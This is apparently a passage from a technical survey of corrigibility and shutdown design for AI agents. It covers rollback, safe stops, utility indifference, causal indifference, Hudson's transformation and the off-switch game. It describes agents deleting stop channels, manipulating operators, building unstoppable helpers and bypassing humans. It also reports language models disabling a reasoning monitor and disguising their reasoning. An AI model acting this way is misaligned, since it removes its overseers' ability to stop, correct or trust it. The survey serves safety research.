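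The ability to abort must also last as long as the machines do. Suppose each new copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of being made with a self-destruct mechanism that doesn't work. After 30 doublings, there are about 1.07 billion machines and about a 66% chance that at least one faulty copy has been made. A faulty machine could pass the fault to all its descendants. Inspectors who tested ten thousand machines would almost certainly find nothing wrong, so they would have to check the copying process.

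### What a way back to the start is worth

Even a perfectly obedient agent can do lasting damage before anyone corrects it. Turner (2022) proved a limit on that damage for agents that can return to their starting state. The theorem is in an appendix to his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which is mainly about power-seeking and attainable utility preservation, a penalty on changes in what an agent could achieve.

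Turner measures the damage by proportional regret. For a given reward function, let V* be the highest expected score that any policy can achieve from the starting state, Vmin the lowest, and V the score of the policy in question. Then

proportional regret = (V* − V) / (V* − Vmin).

If the best possible score is 10, the worst is 2 and a policy scores 8, its proportional regret is 2/8, or 25%. Proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and Turner sets it to 0 when all policies score the same. Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change it.

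Without correction, no policy can guarantee regret below 50% if the true reward function might be either of two exact opposites. A policy that loses 25% of the attainable value under one loses 75% under the other.

Now suppose the agent follows some initial policy for t steps, after which a supervisor replaces it with the best policy for the true reward function. Turner makes two assumptions:

- The supervisor can change the agent's policy to any other policy, which Turner calls perfect corrigibility.
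- After t steps, the agent is certain to be in a state from which it can return to the starting state in k steps with probability 1.

Then, for every reward function, the proportional regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, where γ is the discount factor.

The proof compares the corrected agent with one that first goes back to the start and then follows the best policy. The second agent's trip out and back takes n = t + k steps and earns a discounted reward G, so its total score is G + γⁿV*. The corrected agent does at least as well, since going back is one of its options. An agent could repeat the round trip forever, for a score of G/(1 − γⁿ). No policy scores below Vmin, so G is at least (1 − γⁿ)Vmin. The corrected agent therefore falls short of V* by at most (1 − γⁿ)(V* − Vmin), and dividing by V* − Vmin gives the bound.

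Turner uses a three-state environment to show that the bound can't be any tighter. If the states are pictured as rooms, the agent starts in a hall and must go to either a cupboard or a workshop. From the cupboard it can only return to the hall, and once in the workshop it stays there. The true reward is 0 in the hall, 0.5 in the cupboard and 1 in the workshop. The agent's initial policy sends it to the cupboard, and the supervisor corrects it one step later, so t and k are both 1.

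With γ = 0.9, going straight to the workshop scores 9. The corrected agent gets 0.45 for the cupboard, nothing for returning to the hall and 7.29 for the workshop, for a total of 7.74. The worst policy moves between hall and cupboard forever and scores about 2.37. The proportional regret is therefore 1.26/6.63, or 19%, which is exactly 1 − 0.9².

If the initial policy had sent the agent to the workshop, no correction could have brought it back. If the true reward were 0 in the workshop and 1 in the other two rooms, the best policy would score 10, while the agent would score 1, the worst possible result. Its regret would be 100% even if it obeyed perfectly and the supervisor acted promptly.

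The bound is useful only if correction and return are quick compared with the period that matters. With γ = 0.99, the bound stays below one half for up to 68 steps, which is under six minutes for an agent that acts every five seconds. With γ = 0.9999, it is only 9.5% after 1,000 steps. If only the long-run average counts, a temporary mistake makes no difference.

Turner calls the assumption of perfect corrigibility optimistic, since an agent may resist correction or move out of the supervisor's range. Because the theorem assumes that correction works, it shows only what a way back to the start adds, not that an agent is corrigible. It also applies only if the agent can return to its starting state, which depends on what the state includes. An agent can return to the hall, but it can never return to its starting state if that state also includes the date and everyone's memories.

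### Acts that cannot be undone

One method software engineers use to handle jobs that fail halfway is the saga, which dates from 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a long job into short steps and pairs each with a compensating operation that undoes its side effects. Suppose an agent copies records to a new server, redirects customers there and then emails them the new address. If the email system fails before sending anything, the agent redirects the customers to the old server and then deletes the copies. If it deleted the copies first, customers would briefly be on an empty server.

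If the emails have already gone out, the agent can send a correction but can't make people forget the first message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind. Undoing is harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent has updated the records since the first one moved them, restoring the old version erases the second agent's updates.

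*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later part, but can only partly roll back changes to the agent's surroundings. Restoring one without the other can cause new errors. For example, if an agent that pays a firm's bills goes back to a version of its memory from before it paid the plumber, it may pay the plumber again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns of such duplicated actions after a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

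A rollback mechanism may not work when people need it. The SagaLLM system has a language model write the compensating operations in advance, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* points out that the model may make mistakes in finding the inputs these operations need. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a list of executed actions and has an "undo agent" reverse them. *POLAR* (2026) objects that people can audit such rollbacks only afterwards. To always keep a way back open, an agent has to know before it acts that the undo will work.

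If the agent had to be able to restore the original situation at every moment, it could never send an email or publish a notice, so it couldn't do much useful work. Designers can relax the rule by having a person approve each irreversible act and then treating the resulting situation as the new starting point. The agent should also delay these acts as long as it can. For example, if an agent is moving a company's records to a new system, the company could check the copies before the agent tells customers about the move, while it can still go back. However, many approvals, each reasonable on its own, may together lead to a result the company would never have agreed to.

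### Why a safe state needs a definition

Aborting a plan can do harm. Perez explains that abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Perez also cites the machinery standard IEC 60204-1, which distinguishes between cutting the power at once (stop category 0) and using the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it (category 1).

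An agent told to stop partway through a task may reach a safe state sooner by continuing than by going back. Suppose it is converting a hospital's database to a new format, and partway through neither the old software nor the new can read it. Halting at once would leave doctors without patient records. Restoring the old format would take four hours, but finishing the conversion would take one. Designers should therefore specify which states are safe to halt in, and allow the agent to reach any of them, either by continuing or by going back.

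They also need to make sure that the path does no harm on the way. Computation tree logic can express this with the operator U, for "until":

AG E[no harm U safely halted].

From every state the system can reach, some course of events must lead to a safe halt without causing harm along the way. As with EF, this may depend on the agent's cooperation, since the agent may have to finish its own shutdown. A separate controller that can complete the shutdown would remove that dependence, but someone would have to build and maintain it.

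Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of this requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in sensitive areas like education and the administration of justice. The people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it "to a halt in a safe state" with a stop button or similar means. A separate point lets them disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Both powers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and neither point expressly requires anyone to restore the situation that existed before the system acted.

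These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation removed machinery, where engineers have long experience with safe stops, from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the separate machinery rules by August 2028.

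Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state, who may order a suspension or when a system may resume. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

Many agents may also fall outside the requirement. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that moves an ordinary company's customer records could therefore operate legally in the EU without a stop button that meets Article 14, even after 2028.

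## Utility indifference gives no reason to keep the switch working

A stop button can meet every legal standard and still be useless if the agent has a reason to keep people away from it. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed removing that reason by making the agent value being stopped exactly as much as continuing. Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls this the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

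In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. Normally, an AI that meant to defect would first take control of the explosives or the guard. An AI that valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully would skip this step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The detonator would still work when the guard needed it. This reasoning assumes that disabling the detonator is extra work for the AI.

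### A compensation that balances the two outcomes

Soares and colleagues model the idea in three steps. The agent takes a first action a, people either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action. A normal utility N scores how well the agent does its task, and a shutdown utility S scores how well it shuts down. The obvious way to combine them is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does, but this makes the agent favour whichever case offers more utility. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will accept some loss to prevent a press. It will do the same to cause a press if shutting down scores too high, perhaps by doing harm until the programmers press the button.

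Holtman shows how exact the balance has to be. In the car factory simulation, an electric car built after the press normally earns the agent 1 point, and the agent lobbies for a later press. When Holtman raised the reward to 2 points, the lobbying stopped. At 2.5 points, the agent lobbied for an earlier press. Designers can't know the right reward in advance for a complicated task, and if people choose it at the moment of the press, the agent can lobby them about the reward too.

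Armstrong's solution is to have the agent calculate the balance itself. In the version by Soares and colleagues, the agent's utility is N if nobody presses and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

E stands for the expected value, given what follows the vertical line. The first term pays the agent for everything it loses by being stopped. The second cancels whatever it would gain from shutting down. If p is the probability of a press after action a, the agent's expected utility is

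(1 − p) × E[N | no press, a] + p × (E[S | press, a] + f(a)) = E[N | no press, a].

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering it. Once somebody has pressed the button, the second action can't change f(a), so the agent does whatever scores best under S and shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that before then, the agent behaves exactly like one that has only the normal utility and believes nobody will press the button.

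### What an indifferent agent does with the stop channel

In the migration example, suppose the slow route is worth 8 points to the agent if it isn't halted, and 0 if it is. The route to LOCKED is worth 10, because unplugging the stop channel and then deleting it frees capacity. Nobody presses at START, but there is an even chance that somebody will on the slow route. An ordinary maximiser therefore values the slow route at 4 points and the route to LOCKED at 10, so it deletes the channel. An indifferent agent assumes no press will come and values the slow route at 8, which is still less than 10, so it deletes the channel too.

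Indifference would change the outcome if deleting the channel freed no capacity and took some effort, making the route to LOCKED worth only 7. The ordinary maximiser would still delete the channel, because 7 is more than 4, but the indifferent agent would leave it alone, because 7 is less than 8. Indifference therefore stops an agent from deleting the channel to avoid a press, but not from deleting it to free the capacity it uses.

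Punishing the agent for being unable to shut down doesn't help. Suppose S is 0 if the agent halts after a press and −100 if it keeps running. On the slow route, f is 8 − 0 = 8. On the route to LOCKED, f is 10 − (−100) = 110, so a press there still leaves the agent with 10 points. However large the punishment, the compensation grows to match it. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent takes an action that is better for its task by any margin, even if the action is disastrous if the switch is pressed.

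Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of S and concludes, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". An agent that can rewrite its own code has no more reason to keep its shutdown routine than to keep the channel. Armstrong hoped that a self-improving AI would remain indifferent, but warned that this was "not automatically true".

### Machinery, helpers and a lucky coin

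Soares and colleagues describe an agent that begins a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't if this takes any extra time or computing power. The same applies to an emergency brake or any other equipment useful only in a shutdown, and to every helper the agent creates. An indifferent agent gains nothing from a helper's lack of a switch, but it has no reason to prefer obedient helpers either. If both kinds serve its task equally well, it may build either, and if the disobedient kind is even slightly easier to build, it builds that one.

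The compensation also creates an incentive for the agent to get its shutdown button pressed when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press it.

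*Indifference utility functions* removes this incentive with a different compensation. It compares two cases after a press, one where the agent's utility changes as intended and a rare one where the change fails. With the arm in place, every press comes with tails, so the compensation for a press is based on tails and the agent gains nothing from the arm. In the migration example, however, the agent still compares 8 points with 10, because it is compensated as though the change had failed.

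Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) presents another indifferent agent. According to Soares and colleagues, this agent preserves its shutdown behaviour, but it still acts as if it held false beliefs and may accept bad gambles as a result.

### Preparing for a press without influencing it

An agent would maintain its stop channel if it took seriously the possibility that its stop button would be pressed. The difficulty is giving it a reason to prepare for a press but no reason to cause or prevent one. In *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, Jessica Taylor (2016) describes a method that uses an imaginary three-sided die. With a very small probability, the die lands on the first side, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up. With the same probability, it lands on the second side, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise,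 the button works as usual. The agent receives its normal utility only in the first case, its shutdown utility only in the second, and no utility in the usual case.

In both cases that count, the mechanism decides what happens to the button, so the agent gains nothing by guarding it or pressing it. But the agent does have to be ready for either outcome. The method, now called causal indifference, amounts to choosing the policy that maximises

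E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)],

where "do" means that something outside the agent's influence sets the outcome. Taylor also allows the two terms to have different weights.

Suppose S is 0 if the agent halts after a press and −k if it doesn't. In the migration example, the slow route scores 8 + 0 = 8 and the route to LOCKED scores 10 − k. If k is more than 2, the agent keeps the channel. For the same reason, it will give up some score on its task to make sure its machinery and helpers can stop. As with any penalty, the designers must make k larger than what the agent gains by deleting the channel.

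The agent keeps its connection to the button, but not necessarily what people need to use the button. Suppose a dashboard shows the company how the migration is going, but running it slows the copying. The agent plans for the button to be pressed regardless of what people know, so it has no reason to leave the dashboard on. Carey and Everitt list this lack of incentive to keep the human properly informed as the method's main weakness.

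Taylor identifies two other problems, the first of which is that the agent makes bad bets. The agent counts only cases where whether the button goes down doesn't depend on what anyone wants. With equal weights, it therefore acts as if the button has an even chance of going down on a day when nobody touches it. Anyone with more accurate beliefs could win bets against it.

The second problem is worse for human control. When the mechanism holds the button up, some people will have tried to press it and failed. They may then try to stop the agent by other means, such as the bombs in Taylor's example. The agent earns its normal utility in exactly this case, so it has a reason to prevent these attempts, for instance by manipulating people beforehand. In the migration example, people might cut the power to the server room if the channel failed. The agent would look after the channel and have a reason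 to lock the server room.

Carey and Everitt prove conditions under which each method makes an agent safe to shut down. A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is expected to be worse than stopping it. An agent is cautious if shutting it down is not expected to do harm.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The human must stay vigilant after every first decision that is best for the task if no request comes | The human must stay vigilant under every policy the method might choose |
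| Ability to obey | Every such first decision must leave the agent able to obey | At least one policy must obey |
| Caution | Every policy must be cautious | Every policy the method might choose must be cautious |
| Chance of a request | Under every policy, a request must be neither certain nor impossible | No condition |
| Result, given a large enough penalty for not shutting down | The agent obeys every request that can actually occur | The agent would also obey requests that never occur |

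The second row explains the difference in the migration example. The best first decision for the task leads to LOCKED, where the agent can't obey, so the guarantee for utility indifference doesn't apply. Causal indifference requires only that an obedient policy exists, and the slow route provides one.

The first row is an assumption in both cases, and Carey and Everitt give an example where it fails. An operator wants the agent shut down half of the time, and the agent earns extra reward by manipulating the operator. Under both methods, the agent manipulates the operator and then faithfully does what the operator asks. But a manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown when it is needed, and the result is worse on average than if the agent had simply shut down. As with the stop channel, the agent's motive is the extra reward rather than avoiding a shutdown.

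### Holtman's safety layer

Soares and colleagues also listed five formal requirements for an agent's utility function. It must make the agent shut down when the switch is pressed, give it no incentive to prevent a press and none to cause one, and give it reason to build helpers only if they too obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal utility. Utility indifference fails the requirement about helpers. Soares and colleagues suspected that this requirement conflicts with the last one, since a pure task maximiser wouldn't use any resources to make its helpers obedient.

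Holtman builds on Armstrong's idea of having the agent do the balancing, and proves that the resulting "safety layer" meets all five requirements. Designers can add the layer to any agent that maximises utility, and the agent then has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman leaves open how to limit the damage when an attack on the agent succeeds.

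Under the informal criteria of 2015, a corrigible agent should tend to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it. None of the five formal requirements includes repair, so a proof that an agent meets them all doesn't establish whether it would keep the button working. Holtman later found an agent that provably meets all five and is still less corrigible than people would ideally want.

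### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson presented a newer method, the corrigibility transformation, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, which are changes of goal, including shutdown, that people send through designated channels. The method first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty each time it acts, a power that designers usually try to withhold. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent updates in another way.

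The next step removes the reason to refuse. The transformed goal scores an action by the total that the original goal would be expected to earn if the agent took this action and refused updates. It uses the same score whether the agent refuses or not, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

- score for an action while refusing updates = Q(action, refusing);
- score for the same action while accepting updates = Q(action, refusing) + δ.

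Q is the expected discounted total under the original goal. The agent maximizes only its immediate score, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that alters its goal or the prediction of Q takes effect too late to raise that score. Hudson proves that the transformed agent does just as well at its original task until somebody requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The comparison assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has.

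Hudson tested the method in two simulated grids. In one version of the first test, the agent had to either cross a tile that requested shutdown nine times out of ten or detour to a button that disabled the tile. Across 64 training runs, ordinary agents accepted shutdown in 8% of cases. Agents that could not refuse shutdown detoured to disable the tile in 80% of cases. Agents with the transformed goal never disabled the tile and accepted shutdown in 92% of cases, about as often as the tile requested it.

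In the second test, agents collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make them collect only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, updates took effect in about 5% of trials for ordinary agents and 98% for transformed agents. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit, so updates took effect in only 30% of their trials. A large reward for being updated worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful (96%), but less well when it was scarce (74%, compared with 95% for the transformation).

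Hudson also gave three language models 64 coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. He told them to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When Hudson described the transformed goal to them, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than the grid tests, because Hudson's description of the goal included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", and the models may have just followed that instruction.

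Closing the channel did not help the agent with its task in any of these tests. Switching off the tile was a detour, and disabling the monitor was useful only for avoiding shutdown. In the migration example, closing the channel does help. If the agent refuses updates, the slow route is worth 8 points and the route to LOCKED is worth 10. With a bonus of 1 for accepting, the transformed scores are 9 and 11. The agent therefore deletes the channel, and although it is still willing to accept updates, they can no longer reach it.

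The transformation removes the agent's incentive to block the channel but doesn't ensure that the channel keeps working. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that the method doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates when the agent loses nothing by blocking them. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the channel. In the migration example, that loss would have to exceed 2 points.

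Hudson extends the method to helpers by adding a penalty for actions that create incorrigible agents. The penalty is larger than any reward the task could give, but designers have to supply the list of actions it covers. They could put "delete the channel" on a similar list and use the kernel for forceable stops to identify what else belongs there. In that case, the kernel would keep the way back open, and the transformation would ensure that the agent doesn't resist when people use it.

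### Whether a utility maximiser can be corrigible at all

Turner, who proved the regret bound for agents that can return to their starting state, has argued that one natural definition of corrigibility contradicts itself for an agent with a fixed utility. In his model, an episode lasts ten steps, and utility depends only on the final state, which can be A, B or C. People will soon replace the agent's policy with one that leads to A, unless the agent first disables the correction, which leaves it able to reach any of the three states. The agent is strictly corrigible if none of its best choices disables the correction, and weakly corrigible if at least one of them allows it.

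If the agent cares only about where it ends up, it can't be strictly corrigible, because it could disable the correction and then go to A by itself. It is weakly corrigible only if no other state is better than A. But people also want to be able to send it to B or C if they change their minds. To be weakly corrigible in all three cases, it must value the three states equally, which leaves it with nothing to pursue.

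The utility could also depend on whether the correction took place. Suppose A, B and C are worth 5, 6 and 7 after a correction and 1, 2 and 3 without one. An agent with this utility never disables the correction. But if people would correct it only when manipulated into doing so, it would manipulate them, because even the worst corrected state is better than the best uncorrected one. To avoid both behaviors, it would have to rank corrected states above uncorrected ones when it could disable the correction and below them when it could bring one about by manipulation, and no consistent ranking of the final states allows this.

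The argument assumes that each final state has a fixed value and that the agent can't influence which correction people choose. Turner considers scoring actions as well, which would allow a penalty for disabling the correction, but regards this as a makeshift prohibition and not a deep solution. Armstrong's compensation and Hudson's scores avoid the contradiction in another way, because they depend on what the agent could achieve in its surroundings. Constraining the agent to stay inside the kernel also avoids it, because this removes options without changing how the agent ranks outcomes.

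### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it can get without a press to what it can get after one will reliably act to prevent the press. His design removes that preference. The agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so it neither prefers a long one to a short one nor values them equally. If it valued them equally, adding a small bonus to one would make the agent prefer it, but under this design the agent still has no preference after the bonus is added.

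Under some further conditions, the agent ignores how likely each run length is and compares plans one length at a time. In the migration example, it then has no reason to delete the channel to gain a longer run. But among runs that last to the end, the slow route is worth 8 and the route to LOCKED is worth 10, so the agent still has a reason to delete the channel to do better at its task. Hudson objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, and that the design can reduce performance.

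In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad (2026) broadens the complaint about performance, arguing that technical solutions to the shutdown problem, among which he counts Thornley's, impose a high "safety tax". He also questions whether the problem is as hard as the theorem suggests, because an agent's preferences can depend on what people ask of it. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the duties to repair safety measures and to preserve people's ability to intervene, and Thornley's three requirements don't include them either.

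## The off-switch game and deference from uncertainty

Utility indifference compensates an agent for any utility it loses by being shut down, but ignores what the agent could learn from the shutdown. People usually stop an agent because they think it is about to do something bad, so an agent that wants what is best for them should treat being stopped as evidence against its plan. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that this evidence can give an agent a reason to keep its off switch working, provided it is unsure what people want.

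### Acting, switching off or waiting

The game has one human and one agent, which is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U. The agent wants the best result for her, but knows only how likely each value of U is. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human (for instance by disabling its off switch), for a result worth U;
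- switch itself off, for a result worth 0;
- tell the human what it intends to do and wait, after which she either lets it act, for a result worth U, or switches it off, for a result worth 0.

A rational human lets the agent act if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true on average:

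E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human prevents every loss.

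The argument works only if the human's choice carries information about U. If lightning switched the agent off half the time, waiting would be worth half as much as acting, and the agent would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. An agent that treats the human as a random part of its surroundings likewise sees no benefit in waiting for her.

### Human error and the agent's confidence

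Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e. The agent therefore waits only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate at which the agent stops waiting |
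|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Once the human is too unreliable, the agent switches itself off in the first row and acts without her in the others. A human who is right 95% of the time keeps control of an agent that is 90% sure it is right, but loses control of one that is 99% sure.

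Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the agent is sometimes right not to wait for the human's decision. If a toddler is riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler couldn't judge whether something was wrong.

They also analyse a more realistic kind of error, in which people choose wrongly mostly when little is at stake. A number β measures how error-prone the human is, from 0 for perfect rationality upwards. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when the agent waits if its belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It waits if and only if

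|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits as long as μ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If further evidence halves σ, these limits shrink to a quarter, or ±0.125. An agent with a mean of 0.4 would have waited before but will now act, although its estimate of the action's value hasn't changed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers beliefs and human errors of any shape, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

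### A path that lasts only while the agent can learn from it

In the off-switch game, the agent keeps a path back to human intervention because it expects to learn something from the human. Once it expects to learn too little, it has no reason to keep the path open. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

In the migration example, suppose the migration is worth +10 or −20 points to the company, people there never misjudge whether to stop it, and deleting the stop channel frees capacity worth 2 points. If the agent thinks the migration is good with probability p, keeping the channel saves the company 20 × (1 − p) points on average, which is more than 2 only when p is below 0.9. An agent that is 95% sure the migration is good therefore deletes the channel, even though it cares only about the company's interests and knows that people there would use the channel perfectly.

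The agent may also be able to learn what the human wants from other sources. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision is the only source of information, which they acknowledge is an important limitation. With other sources, an agent might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide whether to act. For example, the migration agent could unplug the channel, read the managers' emails to find out whether they want the migration, and carry on if it concludes that they do.

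People also cannot easily check from outside how long the path back to human intervention will last. They would need to know how sure the agent is, how often it expects them to err, and what else it could learn from. A test in which the agent waits for a human decision shows only that it was unsure enough to wait on that occasion.

### Errors the agent does not know about

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when they aren't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game, in which an agent learns a person's goals by interacting with them.)

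In Carey's example, a cautious action is worth 1. A bold action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes that the bold action is worth either 2 or 54. The agent is still unsure which value applies, and it still learns from the human's instructions. But it prefers the bold action in both cases, so nothing she tells it changes its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. The sign error and the harmful case occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5 points. All the other cases together raise it by at most 1.9 points, so the human would be better off without the agent.

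Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey shutdown orders, so the human can recommend the cautious action and order a shutdown if the agent starts on the bold one. This policy earns 1 point when the agent works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty agent can avoid the place where the button works, it does so, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because agents without the fault then shut down too. A simple form of utility indifference again fails if avoiding the button brings even a small gain.

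Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against wrong models. The agent obeys for a trial period and checks how well it can predict the human's orders. If it predicts them badly, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey replies that an agent may predict perfectly because of the flaw the check is meant to find. For example, its model might treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The agent would correctly predict that the human will choose that action every time, pass the check, and then carry out the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the agent may ignore shutdown orders forever.

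Carey concludes that stopping the agent should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that overrides the rest of the agent. The agent should have a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even if the agent's goal is wrong. This is close to requiring a forceable stop, since the human shouldn't have to rely on the agent's beliefs to stop it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The first reason affects the core of the proof, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. That theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value, and an agent that follows another rule may reject free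 information.

### More than one decision, and questions that cost something

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so an agent that shuts down loses no future opportunities. Suppose the agent has two possible jobs and proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent learns from the order that the first job would do harm. But if the second job is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, staying on to ask about it is worth 6, because the human would reject it if it were bad, while shutting down is worth 0. The agent therefore sits idle and asks again, which may be harmless but disobeys the order to shut down.

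Letting the human give a third answer, "not this job, but stay on", solves the problem if she is rational and knows about both jobs. If she orders a shutdown when she could have given that answer, the agent can infer that the second job isn't worth doing either. But she will make more mistakes in judging longer and more complicated plans, which gives the agent more reason to overrule her.

Questions also take up people's time. If the agent in the table is 90% sure and the human never errs, asking her gains 2 points, so the agent won't ask if her time is worth more than that. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved that when communication reduces utility, an agent without uncertainty always avoids supervision, even if the human is perfectly rational. An agent with uncertainty defers only when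 the expected benefit makes up for the loss.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned a simulated person's tastes from 30 error-prone choices. When the agent kept only a single best estimate of those tastes, as an ordinary neural network does, it never deferred. Three other versions also estimated how wrong they might be, and even a rough estimate was enough to make them defer sometimes.

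An agent may also ask too late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey and experimental study, points out that deferring to a person can help most before the agent commits itself, and may help less as side effects accumulate. A measure of uncertainty should therefore trigger a warning while recovery is still possible. In the migration example, an agent that first becomes uncertain in LOCKED may be willing to defer, but by then nobody can stop it.

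### When each side knows something the other does not

An agent may know things about its work that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the agent's best choice may then be to bypass the human, even one who is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the agent wants.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

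| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, she can base her decision only on her own version. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average. The best plan is for the agent to run code for version 1.0 without asking, and to wait only when it has code for version 2.0. When the agent asks, she then knows its code is for version 2.0, and she refuses if the code would crash her computer. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75 on average.

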